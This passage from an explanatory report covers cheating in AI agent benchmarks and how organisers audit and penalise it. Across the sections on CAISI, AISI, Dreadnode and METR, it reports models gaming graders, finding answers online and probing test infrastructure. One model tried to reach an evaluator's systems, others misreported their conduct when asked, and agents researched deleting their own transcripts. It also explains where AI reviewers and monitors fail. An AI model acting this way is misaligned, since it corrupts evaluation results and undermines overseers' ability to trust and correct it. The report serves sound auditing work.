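These tests are much easier to apply than the 2020 wording. "A priori knowledge" of the kind SPEC described in 2024 would count against an optimisation under the first test. The second is easy to meet, since an optimisation that more than doubles the speed of a benchmark could pass with a 2% gain on one other program. But if the first test also applies, that gain isn't enough on its own to make the optimisation admissible.

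SPEC relies on its members to check results published elsewhere. Any member may ask for the complete files behind a public claim, and the tester has ten working days to supply them.

### Warning signs

These cases suggest several signs to look for. They differ greatly in how often an honest entry would show them.

| Warning sign | Where it would have helped | Honest entries it would also flag |
|---|---|---|
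| Score far above the rest | PetFinder, if the score really was 0.912 | Many breakthroughs, such as SuperVision's lead of almost ten points in 2012 |
| One test out of line with the others | Intel's compiler | Systems with a real strength in that kind of task |
| Long chains of functions with vague names | PetFinder | Very many, since contest code is often untidy |
| Large tables or encoded data of unknown origin | PetFinder | Entries with pretrained weights or legitimate lookup tables, until the team explains them |
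| Code that checks for a benchmark's name or number of queries | MLPerf's ban on detection | A few, for instance where a check only makes the program compatible with a machine |
| Advantage over rivals disappears on new problems | PetFinder | Entries that overfitted the public examples without breaking a rule |
| Answers stay correct after someone damages the model | MLPerf's ban on stored answers | Almost none, if the damage is serious enough |

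The signs near the top are quick to check but weak. Suppose a contest has 2,000 entries, ten of them dishonest, and a sign appears in all ten and in 2% of the others. It would flag about 50 entries, about 40 of them honest. An organiser can use such a sign to decide which code to read first, but should get an explanation from the team and run a stronger test before accusing anyone. It makes sense to run the stronger tests on the few entries in line for a prize even if nothing looks wrong, because BestPetting deliberately made its entry look legitimate.

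## Auditing the transcripts of AI agents

BestPetting's program did only what its developers had built it to do. An AI agent chooses its own actions during the test, so an organiser who finds a violation also has to work out who committed it. In developer cheating, the people who submit an entry break the rules, for instance by putting answers into the harness. In model cheating, the AI model breaks the rules during the test, for instance by looking up a published solution, possibly without its developers' knowledge.

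Evaluators use the terms "cheating" and "reward hacking" differently. Terminal-Bench reserves "cheating" for submitters and uses "reward hacking" for a model that passes a task through a loophole without showing the skill being tested. Government evaluators, who run the models themselves and so have no submitters, call this model behaviour "cheating".

A model that looks up an answer does so during the test, so the transcript normally records it. But developers can break a rule before the transcript begins, for example by putting the answers in the harness, and the transcript may then show only an agent that solves tasks quickly and correctly. Terminal-Bench therefore announced an AI judge that would read every successful attempt to find cheating by models. To find cheating by developers, it relies on automatic checks of the configuration and on outsiders noticing problems later.

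### Developer cheating on Terminal-Bench

The Terminal-Bench team lists four cases of developer cheating and reports how the developers responded:

| Entry | What the team found | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|
| OB-1, from OpenBlock (version 1.0) | Changed time limits | Said it did not know this was cheating, and resubmitted |
| OB-1, from OpenBlock | Encrypted solutions inside the agent program | Apologised publicly |
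| Pilot, from QuantFlow | Each task's tests uploaded during set-up | Called it an accident in adapting its own testing code |
| ForgeCode | Solutions from the internet in a file that the agent wrote at the start | None reported |

OpenBlock's explanation for the time limits is believable, and Terminal-Bench (2025) accepted at the time that the company had acted in good faith. The team also clarified its documentation, which suggests the rule had been easy to miss. The encrypted solutions are much harder to explain as a mistake, because encryption hides them from anyone who inspects the program.

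QuantFlow's account is plausible, since developers often run a benchmark's tests on their own machines while building an agent. But seeing the tests gives the agent the same advantage whether or not anyone intended it, so the score is invalid.

### Patterns across many transcripts

Some violations become clear only when someone compares transcripts. An agent that opens a test file may just be exploring its environment, and a reviewer who reads only that transcript may not realise that the file shouldn't be there. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meerkat, a tool for finding such violations. Meerkat groups similar transcripts into clusters, and an AI agent then searches the clusters for a violation that the auditor has described in ordinary language. The agent looks more closely wherever something seems suspicious, so it can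 compare transcripts without studying every one in detail.

On Terminal-Bench 2, the audit found that the entry Pilot read test files in 415 of 429 transcripts (97%). Because this happened in nearly every run, across unrelated tasks, the most likely explanation is that the harness supplied the files, rather than the model finding them by chance. QuantFlow's own account matches this explanation.

ForgeCode was first on the leaderboard with 81.8%. When Stein and colleagues replaced the affected runs, its score fell to about 71.7%, which would have put it 14th. The difference is about nine of the benchmark's 89 tasks. They suspect a bug in a further case on another programming benchmark.

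It is hard to say whether the model or the developers cheated in the ForgeCode case. The model fetched the solutions during a preparatory step that the developers had designed, and the resulting file carried them into the main attempt. The Terminal-Bench team lists the case as developer cheating but handled it as it would model cheating, by setting the affected attempts to zero. Nothing in the team's account shows that ForgeCode's developers wanted the agent to look up answers.

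Setting an attempt to zero is a reasonable penalty, but the SWE-Bench Pro experiment by Dan and colleagues showed that agents would often have succeeded without help. Replacing the attempt with a new run therefore gives a better estimate of what an agent can do.

Stein and colleagues could carry out this audit because Terminal-Bench's transcripts were available to outsiders. SWE-bench's logs were also public. After users discovered that agents could find later fixes in a repository's history, people could use the logs to check how much this had affected earlier results, as CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* points out.

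### CAISI's search of its own logs

CAISI counts any solution that violates the evaluator's intent as cheating. It looked only for cheating by models, since it had run the tests itself. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, divides the cases into two categories: solution contamination, in which the model gets information that improperly reveals the answer, and grader gaming, in which it passes the automatic grader without doing the task as intended.

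| Benchmark | What models did | Category | Share of logs with a successful cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked at later versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that only suited the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the target without using the intended vulnerability | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

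These averages combine models with very different rates. According to CAISI, all five cases of grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks, so its rate was 1.0%. On Cybench, GPT-5 accounted for three cases and o3 for one.

In the CVE-Bench cases, by contrast, several models cheated, but mostly on the same few of the 15 tasks. When many models find the same way around a task, the task probably has a defect, and repairing it will do more good than blaming any one model. The harness is the first thing to check when a single entry uses the same workaround on almost every task, as Pilot did.

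Failed cheating was much more common than successful cheating. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench task without solving it, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none guessed correctly. Failed guesses don't distort a score, but they show that a low rate of successful cheating may be due more to the task's design than to the model's good behavior.

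### How CAISI built its reviewer

CAISI had far too many transcripts for people to read them all, so it used AI models as reviewers. As CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains, each reviewer receives the transcript together with three kinds of guidance:

- a list of known types of cheating on that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and an "other" category for anything new
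- the score that the original grader gave
- the intended solution, such as the real fix for a software bug or a write-up of a hacking challenge

Three different models review each transcript. Each one identifies any type of cheating it finds, rates its confidence from 1 to 10, explains its reasons and cites the relevant messages. CAISI counts a detection if the average confidence is at least 5. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one model's mistake, but it can also discard a correct detection by only one model, because ratings of 9, 2 and 2 average only 4.3.

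CAISI gave the reviewers the scores and solutions because early versions had difficulty telling from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded. They also raised false alarms on hacking challenges, where organisers hide answers in many ways and a legitimate route can look like a shortcut. The solutions help reviewers recognise the intended route.

The first reviewers were deliberately "overzealous" and might, for example, flag every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the expected one. People then read the flagged transcripts and tightened the definitions. This order makes sense because people can quickly dismiss false alarms but never see the cases that the reviewers miss. Human reviewers also confirmed every successful cheat in the published figures.

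### The UK institute's study of five models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published a similar study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, in July 2026. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model must hack into a simulated system to find a hidden string while staying within a defined scope. The study counts an action as cheating if the model takes it as a shortcut to its goal and it falls outside that scope or breaks an explicit rule. The models had not been prompted to cheat.

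The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how often each of the five models attempted to cheat: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the other models had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, the differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates probably isn't.

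These rates can't be compared directly with CAISI's, which are much lower, because AISI counted attempts and CAISI counted successes. AISI says that it also reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated in them without being caught, though this assurance can't cover cheating that nobody noticed. The extra checking delays results. AISI also notes that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

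The most common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own infrastructure, which set off a security alert. No harm resulted, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

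AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. According to CAISI's *Background*, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic had found that more capable models generally cheated more. Those researchers used impossible versions of common benchmarks, a different kind of test from AISI's, and five models are too few to settle the question.

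### Asking the model or reading its reasoning

The easiest audit is to ask each model afterwards whether it did anything prohibited. AISI tried this and found that models didn't consistently admit to what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it, and AISI accepts that they may sometimes have misunderstood the rules. An honest model that has misread a rule will deny breaking it, just as a dishonest one would, so a denial is weak evidence that the model followed the rules.

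Many models write out their reasoning as they work, but auditors often won't find an admission of cheating there. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it sets its own amount of reasoning before each step. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the violation in 40% of cases. AISI excluded GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from this comparison because it didn't have full access to their reasoning, and the organiser of a public leaderboard may well have less access than a government institute.

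A model that discusses cheating in its reasoning has not necessarily cheated. AISI found that models that considered whether an action would break the rules sometimes refrained and sometimes went ahead. A reviewer that searched only for talk of cheating would flag both cases. The auditor therefore has to look at what the model did, and use the reasoning mainly to understand why.

### How false alarms swamp rare cases

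AI reviewers make many mistakes on long transcripts. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) compares AI reviewers with people on several benchmarks. For one type of flaw, access to the answer, GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the transcripts that had it and correctly cleared 84% of those that didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only 42% but cleared 95%.

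Suppose, as an invented example, that reviewers with these error rates check 10,000 transcripts, and that the model cheated in 100 of them:

| Reviewer | Cheating transcripts flagged | Honest transcripts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70 | 1,584 | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 495 | 8% |
| Either of the two | 75 | 1,980 | 4% |
| Average of the two, rounded down | 39 | 396 | 9% |

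GPT-5.4 wrongly flags 16% of the 9,900 honest transcripts, so its false alarms outnumber its correct flags by more than twenty to one. An organiser who published the raw result would report cheating in 16.5% of runs, when the true figure is 1%. If cheating were ten times as common, about a third of the same reviewer's flags would be correct. At the original rate, the reviewer would have to clear 99.3% of honest transcripts for half its flags to be correct.

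The reviewer still saves time. If a person needs 15 minutes per transcript, checking 1,654 flags takes about 410 hours, compared with 2,500 for reading everything. As a further check on false alarms, Terminal-Bench lets submitters challenge its judge's findings, and said it would publish the judge so that they could check their own entries first. But a dishonest developer could also use the published judge to find out which violations it misses.

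The error rates in the example may somewhat overstate how often AI reviewers misjudge cheating. Mohl and colleagues defined access to answers broadly enough to include tasks whose instructions gave too much away, and they say they didn't try to get the best possible performance from their reviewers. But the human graders had seen the AI reviewers' output, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

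Other tests also suggest that agent transcripts are hard to review. *RH-Detect* (2026) reports that two general-purpose models exceeded 93% accuracy in spotting reward hacking overall, but that the four strongest reviewers were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two sources with long transcripts of tool use. Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare events, since a reviewer that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate in the invented example.

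Finding the exact step where an agent cheated is harder still. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to identify the cheating commands in 169 transcripts, some of which the researchers had planted. It found about 69% of the cheating commands, and only 55% of the commands it flagged were actually cheating.

### Why reviewers go wrong

Many review errors come from missing context. The reviewers in the study by Mohl and colleagues flagged almost every CVE-Bench transcript, probably because the benchmark asks agents to look for information they aren't supposed to have. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, the reviewers treated missing software as a fault, although installing it was part of the task.

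The reviewers also correctly identified some problems that people might have missed. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent was told to run three programs and read a label off the resulting graph. It found the label in the program that draws the graph and never ran the full sequence. One reviewer explained this and cited the relevant messages, and the human grader agreed that the shortcut undermined the task.

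Sometimes even people can't decide whether a model broke the rules. In a CVE-Bench run, a model used a secret key that it apparently remembered from its training. The human grader and both AI reviewers rated this only a potential violation, because the key was public knowledge about the software.

A reviewer with too little context can do worse than chance. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a small test in which a model reviewed runs using only the task, the transcript and the result. It missed 65% of the cheating runs and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones. According to the paper, a transcript shows what the agent tried, but a reviewer may have to read the grader's code to know whether the attempt could have affected the score. CAISI's reviewers had the intended solutions, which probably helped them avoid many such errors.

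Evaluators from AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations give further advice in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). The paper warns that AI reviewers sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript, and suggests making them cite the passage. It also warns that some models favour their own output or that of similar models. On a leaderboard, a reviewer model from one company might therefore judge that company's entries more leniently. Using reviewers from several companies and checking whether their verdicts differ by entrant would reduce this risk.

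### Why detected rates are lower bounds

CAISI and AISI both describe their rates as lower bounds. In the invented example, people who checked all of GPT-5.4's flags would confirm 70 cases and report a rate of 0.7%, although the true rate is 1%. Human checking removes the false alarms but can't recover the 30 cases that GPT-5.4 never flagged.

The description fits CAISI's figures better than AISI's. CAISI had people confirm each successful cheat, so its published rates should contain few false alarms. AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on known cheating. But in its account, AISI doesn't report how often the monitor raised false alarms or missed cheating, or say that people confirmed every attempt. If the monitor wrongly flagged just 3% of honest runs, false alarms would make up more than a third of the 7.8% reported for Claude Mythos Preview.

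Testing a reviewer on known cases can't show how well it finds methods that nobody has thought of. The reviewer can also check only what the log contains. After OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had researched ways to alter or delete their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that the grader would read them. Organisers should therefore record transcripts on a system that the agent can't reach.

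Later audits of cybersecurity tests have found much more cheating than CAISI did. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports on an audit in which the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and examined each of the 1,518 transcripts. With the standard instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

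Kouremetis contrasts this with CAISI's 0.3% on Cybench and with 3.4% in the Meerkat study by Stein and colleagues. The three figures aren't directly comparable, because CAISI's is a share of all runs and the other two are shares of successful ones. As a share of all runs, Dreadnode's figure is about 15%, still some fifty times CAISI's. More thorough auditing and newer models may each explain part of the gap. In CAISI's logs, only o3 and GPT-5, which were among the most recent models, found Cybench answers online.

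Dreadnode's strictest instructions listed the prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. An auditor who looked mainly for web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

### Estimating what the reviewer missed

Dubois and colleagues recommend that people also read a sample of the unflagged transcripts. This is the right check, but it requires a large sample when cheating is rare. In the invented example, GPT-5.4 leaves 8,346 transcripts unflagged, and 30 of them contain cheating. Someone who read 200 of these at random would have about an even chance of finding no cheating.

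Mohl and colleagues calculate how many transcripts a reviewer must check to rule out a given rate of violations. If 5% of transcripts contain a violation and the reviewer catches half of them, the chance of finding none in 120 transcripts is (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)¹²⁰, or just under 5%. Finding no violations in 120 transcripts is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 5%. To rule out 0.3%, the rate that CAISI found on Cybench, the same reviewer would need to check about 2,000 transcripts and find no violations.

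Impossible tasks, like those in the study by Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, avoid the errors a reviewer can make in interpreting a transcript, because any pass reveals cheating when no legitimate solution exists. Some leading models cheated on most of these tasks. This rate doesn't apply to ordinary tasks, where a model can often succeed honestly, but an organiser could mix a few impossible tasks into a benchmark and read the transcripts of any entry that passes them.

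## Ruling on violations and choosing penalties

After an audit confirms a violation, the organiser must decide what happens to the entry and the people behind it. Responses have ranged from ignoring a small fault to banning someone for life.

### From a waiver to a lifetime ban

These rules and rulings are in rough order of severity:

| Penalty | Competition | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
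| Overlook the fault | MLPerf | Less than 2% effect on performance in total, and no effect on the ranking | Review committee, on which the submitters vote |
| Require a correction | MLPerf | The committee upholds an objection, or the submitter accepts it | Review committee; the objector checks the fix |
| Score the affected run as failed | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | The model passes a task through a loophole | Terminal-Bench team, with an AI judge |
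| Score a whole domain as failed | International Planning Competition 2023, learning tracks | One invalid plan in that domain | Organisers |
| Move to the open division | MLPerf | The submitter's fix is inadequate | Review committee |
| Remove the result | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | The developer alters the benchmark or gives the agent task-specific information | Terminal-Bench team, which also decides whether the developer may resubmit |
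| Disqualify | SAT Competition 2026 | One wrong answer or certificate | Organisers, using the checker's verdict |
| Exclude for a period | ImageNet 2015 | At least 200 submissions through 30 or more accounts | Organisers, after consulting senior researchers |
| Ban for life | Kaggle's PetFinder contest | Test answers hidden in the winning program | Kaggle |

MLPerf's thresholds depend on when someone finds the fault. During the review, the committee may waive a fault below 2% if the submitter agrees to correct it in future rounds. Once a result is published, the threshold is whether the correction would reduce performance by more than 5%. A submitter may therefore have to fix a 3% fault that a rival finds during the review, while the same fault could stand if someone found it a month later. This gives rivals a reason to look early and gives buyers stable figures, but a 3% difference can easily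 decide first place. Published results sometimes change or become invalid, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* page, which links to a public log of the changes.

MLCommons has separate penalties for companies that misuse MLPerf results in their marketing. A company has three business days to take down the offending material. Depending on how serious the violation is, MLCommons may request corrections, announce the violation publicly or refuse the company's future submissions. If the company keeps breaking the guidelines, MLCommons may permanently mark its results as non-compliant.

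### When one error costs the whole entry

The SAT Competition has the harshest rule for an ordinary mistake. In 2026, a solver that gives one wrong answer or certificate can't win any award, and the organisers mark it as disqualified on the results page. Entrants can't withdraw a solver after the deadline for final versions, so they can't avoid the penalty that way.

The competition has always been strict about wrong answers in the years below, but it has treated faulty proofs in several ways:

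| Year | Wrong answer | Correct "unsatisfiable" answer with a rejected proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Disqualification | No credit for the problem |
| 2020 | Disqualification | Move to the No-Limits track, without main-track awards |
| 2023 | Disqualification | No credit for the problem |
| 2024 | Disqualification | Disqualification |
| 2026 | Disqualification | Disqualification |

If the checker runs out of time, the solver loses credit only for that problem. *The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) reports 44 such timeouts. The leniency makes sense because a proof that takes too long to check may still be valid.

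A related contest for pseudo-Boolean solvers applies the same principle more narrowly. Roussel (2024), in *Solver Requirements for the Competition of Pseudo-Boolean Solvers*, argues that if a solver gives one wrong answer in a category, nobody can trust its other results there. The solver drops out of that category's ranking, but the organisers still publish its results. A crash counts only as "unknown", because a solver that crashes is "bugged, but not incorrect".

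Roussel's argument is strong for answers that nobody can check. An engineer who learns that a solver once declared a faulty circuit safe can't tell which of its other answers to believe. The argument is weaker for a rejected proof in the SAT Competition, where the checker tests every proof separately, so a bad one harms nobody. In that case, disqualification mainly gives authors a reason to test their solvers properly.

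The planning rule falls between these. In the 2023 learning tracks, one invalid plan made every task in its domain count as unsolved, and invalid plans in more than one domain disqualified the entry. In a contest with ten domains of equal size, an entry would lose credit for at most a tenth of the problems after its first invalid plan. This penalty reasonably matches the likely damage, since a bug triggered by some feature of a domain may well affect other problems in that domain.

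Under the 2008 International Planning Competition's *Evaluation schema*, a planner in the optimization tracks scored zero for a domain if any of its plans there was not optimal. But the organisers promised to try to let the team fix the bug responsible and rerun the planner on that domain, as far as time and the secrecy of the test allowed.

### Does intent matter?

All the SAT and planning rules above impose strict liability, meaning they apply whether or not the entrant meant to break them. This seems right for scores. A score that depended on forbidden help is misleading even if the help was accidental, so the organiser can correct or remove it without proving intent. But a ban punishes people, so it should require evidence that they acted deliberately or at least very carelessly.

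Terminal-Bench treated these questions separately when it ruled on QuantFlow. It removed the entry even though QuantFlow called the uploaded tests an accident, and then invited the company to resubmit. Kaggle's lifetime ban in the PetFinder case is easy to defend, because disguising stolen answers as ordinary functions has to be deliberate. Baidu's use of 30 accounts is also good evidence of intent, even if the wording of the limit was ambiguous.

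The details of a violation sometimes help to distinguish a bug from fraud. OpenBlock's first Terminal-Bench entry set all the time limits to 30 minutes. According to Terminal-Bench, this raised the limit for 75 tasks, most of which normally allow five minutes, but left two unchanged and lowered it for three. Someone trying to gain as much as possible would not have lowered any limits. The pattern fits a developer who chose one convenient setting for everything, which supports the organisers' view that the company acted in good faith. Terminal-Bench later reported encrypted solutions in the same company's agent, which makes that view less certain but doesn't show that the time-limit violation was deliberate.

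The organiser's own tools may also be at fault. Balyo, Heule and colleagues (2023), in *The Results of SAT Competition 2023*, acknowledge that the new proof checkers were not yet mature, so a faulty checker could have caused a proof to be rejected. In CHC-COMP (2025), a contest for solvers of a kind of logical formula that arises in program verification, solvers disagreed on some answers. A volunteer worked out the correct answers and explained each change, and the organisers asked anyone affected to comment. If the organisers had relied on the original answer key, they might have penalised solvers that were right.

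*The CADE ATP System Competition* describes CASC, a contest for theorem provers (programs that search for mathematical proofs), which places the burden of proof on entrants when the facts are unclear. After the contest, the organisers test the high-ranking systems on a much larger set of problems. They retrospectively disqualify any system found to be unsound, unless someone can show that the fault did not affect the contest. This is fair for technical faults, because entrants know their own programs best, but it would be a bad rule for accusations of dishonesty, because people can rarely prove that they did not intend something.

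### Rules that change after the deadline

Because no rulebook covers everything, CASC has a catch-all rule, "No cheating is allowed", and lets its panel disqualify entrants for unfairness and adjust the rules in case of misuse. Such a clause lets organisers stop a trick that nobody foresaw. But it gives entrants little idea of what they may not do, so it is a poor basis for punishing someone who interpreted the written rules reasonably.

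The SAT organisers handled a gap in their rules well. In 2023 they found that the rules did not cover correct answers with wrong proofs. They gave no credit for such answers that year and announced that, starting in 2024, wrong proofs would lead to disqualification. This gave entrants time to test their solvers against the stricter rule.

OpenBlock's score came from longer time limits than anyone else had, so Terminal-Bench replaced it with a footnote until the company resubmitted. The ruling was mild, and OpenBlock's OB-1 was back in first place on the leaderboard a day after the announcement. Terminal-Bench clarified its documentation on time limits only after the ruling. The unclear documentation was a good reason not to punish OpenBlock, but it did not justify keeping the score.

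The deepfake contest went worse, because the team that lost first place learned how the organisers interpreted the documentation rules only after it could no longer retrain. SMT-COMP avoids this problem for descriptions of entries. The rules by Winterer and colleagues let the organisers withdraw an entry if its team doesn't improve an inadequate description when asked, but both the request and the correction come before the deadline for final versions.

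A benchmark that runs continuously has no natural point at which new rules begin. Terminal-Bench, now at version 4.0, uses its version numbers to show how each change affects old entries. When the first number changes, old entries must be rerun, for instance because the tasks or time limits changed. When the second changes, the organisers only have to regrade the old runs, for instance after closing a loophole in a test. When the third changes, old results remain usable. An old entry can therefore become out of date without anyone ruling it a violation.

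### Hearing the entrant

An entrant should see the evidence and have time to answer before a ruling becomes final. In 2014 the SAT Competition gave participants time to check that its own software had not caused a problem. The organisers of the 2023 planning competition made teams responsible for finding errors. They gave each team the logs, measurements and verdict for every run, and planned at least two rounds of corrections. Teams had to describe each bug fix in detail, and could also report mistakes by the organisers.

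CASC carries out part of this process before the contest, when teams can still fix a bug rather than only argue about the penalty. In one of its schedules, it sends out reports of soundness tests on 6 July, allows repairs until 13 July and starts the competition on 17 July.

When a published MLPerf result is disputed, the investigator must include the submitter's response in the report. Terminal-Bench lets developers challenge its judge's findings, but the deepfake contestants had little recourse.

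### Naming the violator

Publishing a violation warns readers and lets them judge the ruling, but a mistaken accusation is hard to take back. Terminal-Bench named the developers in its four cases and included any explanations they had given. This seems better than publishing only a verdict, because readers can distinguish encrypted solutions from an accidental upload. ImageNet likewise published the Baidu team's apology along with its own figures.

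Withdrawal rules also affect what the public learns. SAT entrants can't withdraw after the final deadline, and Roussel's rules forbid it once the organisers have used computing time on a solver. MLPerf submitters may withdraw results until a week before publication, so a company that loses an objection can withdraw without any public record of the violation.

### Judges with a stake in the result

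Competing submitters to MLPerf judge each other's entries, and they can also vote to exclude an entry they consider deceptive. Exclusion requires the votes of two thirds of the submitters, rounded up. With 20 submitters that would be 14 votes, so the accused company and six allies could block it. The high threshold protects a company against a narrow, hostile majority, but it could also help a supplier with many customers among the submitters keep a deceptive entry in the results.

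The SAT Competition instead barred its organisers from competing in 2014. An organiser can still have ties to entrants, as in 2023, when one worked with three groups at Carnegie Mellon University that wanted to take part. According to Balyo and colleagues, this organiser submitted no problems and took no part in the selection or in decisions that affected the winners. The precaution was worth taking, because one of the three groups won the main track. The organisers also reported that the winner's own problems had not affected the result.

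CHC-COMP's 2026 organisers had contributed to two of the competing solvers. Bajzi and Britikov (2026) argue that this was not a conflict of interest because every solver would run on all the available problems. That stops the organisers from choosing problems that suit their own solvers, but it doesn't help if they have to decide which of two solvers gave the wrong answer, as happened in 2025, or what the penalty should be. The contest still had no agreed penalty for wrong results that year. An outsider should make those decisions.

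### Do penalties deter?

The SAT Competition's figures concern bugs rather than deliberate cheating. SAT Competition 2020 reports that the organisers disqualified six of that year's 64 main-track submissions for wrong solutions and demoted four for invalid proofs. In 2024, the first year in which an invalid proof meant disqualification, they found no wrong certificates. But the main track had only 14 solvers that year. If each had independently had the same 10-in-64 chance of an error as in 2020, there would still have been about a 9% chance of no errors.

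The stricter rule may have helped, but the proof checkers and the entrants had changed as well. Solver authors may also test most carefully where mistakes are heavily penalized. Engineers at Amazon Web Services, which ran the parallel and cloud tracks, complained in 2024 that submissions were poorly tested and that debugging them by hand took most of the engineers' effort. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) announced a penalty for poorly tested submissions. From 2026, authors would receive tests in advance, and solvers that failed them would be disqualified.

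The evidence on whether rules and threatened penalties deter deliberate cheating is mixed. BYUCTF and RITSEC CTF both had rules against AI use, yet between them the organisers removed more than 160 teams, some for other violations. The rules didn't deter everyone, though nobody knows how many more teams would have cheated without them. Dreadnode's strictest instructions greatly reduced cheating by AI models, but those instructions listed the forbidden behaviour as well as warning of automatic failure, so the improvement may have come from clearer rules rather than from the threat.

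A simple calculation shows why the chance of detection matters so much. Let *G* be what an undetected cheat gains, *p* the chance of detection, and *S* the extra cost of being caught, beyond losing the gain. Cheating pays on average if

*(1 − p) × G > p × S*

For a prize of $10,000 and a 20% chance of detection, the extra cost, *S*, has to exceed $40,000 to make cheating unprofitable. If the chance of detection is 50%, *S* only has to exceed $10,000, so better audits can allow much smaller penalties. Scoring only the affected runs as failed is a weak deterrent for a developer whose agent would have failed those tasks anyway, because *S* is then zero unless publicity does some damage.

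### A procedure for a borderline case

In an invented contest for coding agents, the organisers draw 200 test tasks at random from a public collection of 1,000, without saying which. The leading agent solves 150 and the runner-up 146. A reviewer then finds 40 notes in the leader's harness, each about one task in the public collection, such as "this program needs an older compiler". Nine concern test tasks, eight of which the agent solved. The rules banned "solutions to test tasks" in the harness. A week after the deadline, the organisers wrote on the forum that notes counted as solutions.

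They could decide the case in six steps:

1. **Preserve and reproduce the evidence.** The organisers save the entry and its transcripts, and confirm that the agent read the relevant note in all nine runs.
2. **Find the rule as it stood at the deadline.** It banned solutions, and advice about a compiler arguably isn't one. The forum post came too late to count against the team.
3. **Show the team the evidence and ask for an explanation.** The team says it wrote the notes during practice, whenever its agent failed a task, and supplies a dated history of the file. The numbers fit this account. Forty tasks chosen without knowledge of the test should include about 40 × 200 / 1,000 = 8 test tasks, and the reviewer found nine.
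4. **Measure what the help was worth.** The organisers delete the notes and run the nine tasks five times each. The agent passes 25 of the 45 attempts, which corresponds to five tasks instead of eight.
5. **Correct the score.** The agent solved 142 other tasks, so its new total is 147. Scoring all nine tasks as failed would leave it with 142 and give first place to the runner-up. That would take away eight tasks for help that was worth about three.
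6. **Decide separately whether to punish anyone.** People with no stake in the ranking should do this. Here the rule was unclear and the team hid nothing, so they impose no penalty. They publish the corrected score with a footnote and rewrite the rule for the next contest.

The leader keeps first place by a single task, a margin that could easily be due to chance, so the organisers might prefer to run both agents again or split the prize. If 35 of the 40 notes had concerned test tasks, chance could not plausibly account for that many, and the team would have to say how it knew which tasks to prepare for. If the team had no good answer, the organisers would have grounds to remove the entry and exclude the team from the next contest.

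## Applying the rules to capability and safety evaluations

The organisers of that invented contest wanted to know which of two coding agents was better. A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or carrying out AI research without human control. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. A safety evaluator would instead ask how many of the 200 tasks an agent could solve with good notes, plenty of time and a skilled operator.

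### Comparison or ceiling

Contest organisers try to give entrants equal conditions in order to compare them fairly, but safety evaluators often want to find the most a model could do with a skilled user.

Allowing too few resources is more dangerous in a safety evaluation than in a contest, where an entrant that runs out of time only loses a few places. A dangerous model may look harmless if it runs out of time, and its developer may release it without the safeguards it needs. Thousands of users will then try better prompts, longer runs and new harnesses, and some of them may find abilities that the evaluator missed.

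Too much help is also misleading. If a model finds the answers online, or a person steers it past the hard steps, the score overstates its abilities. The developer might then hold back a useful model unnecessarily.

The two purposes also call for different ways of counting attempts. Suppose a model breaks into a test system in 5% of its attempts. A contest would reasonably score it at 5%. But for an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts, the relevant figure is the 92% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), because the attacker usually knows when a break-in has worked.

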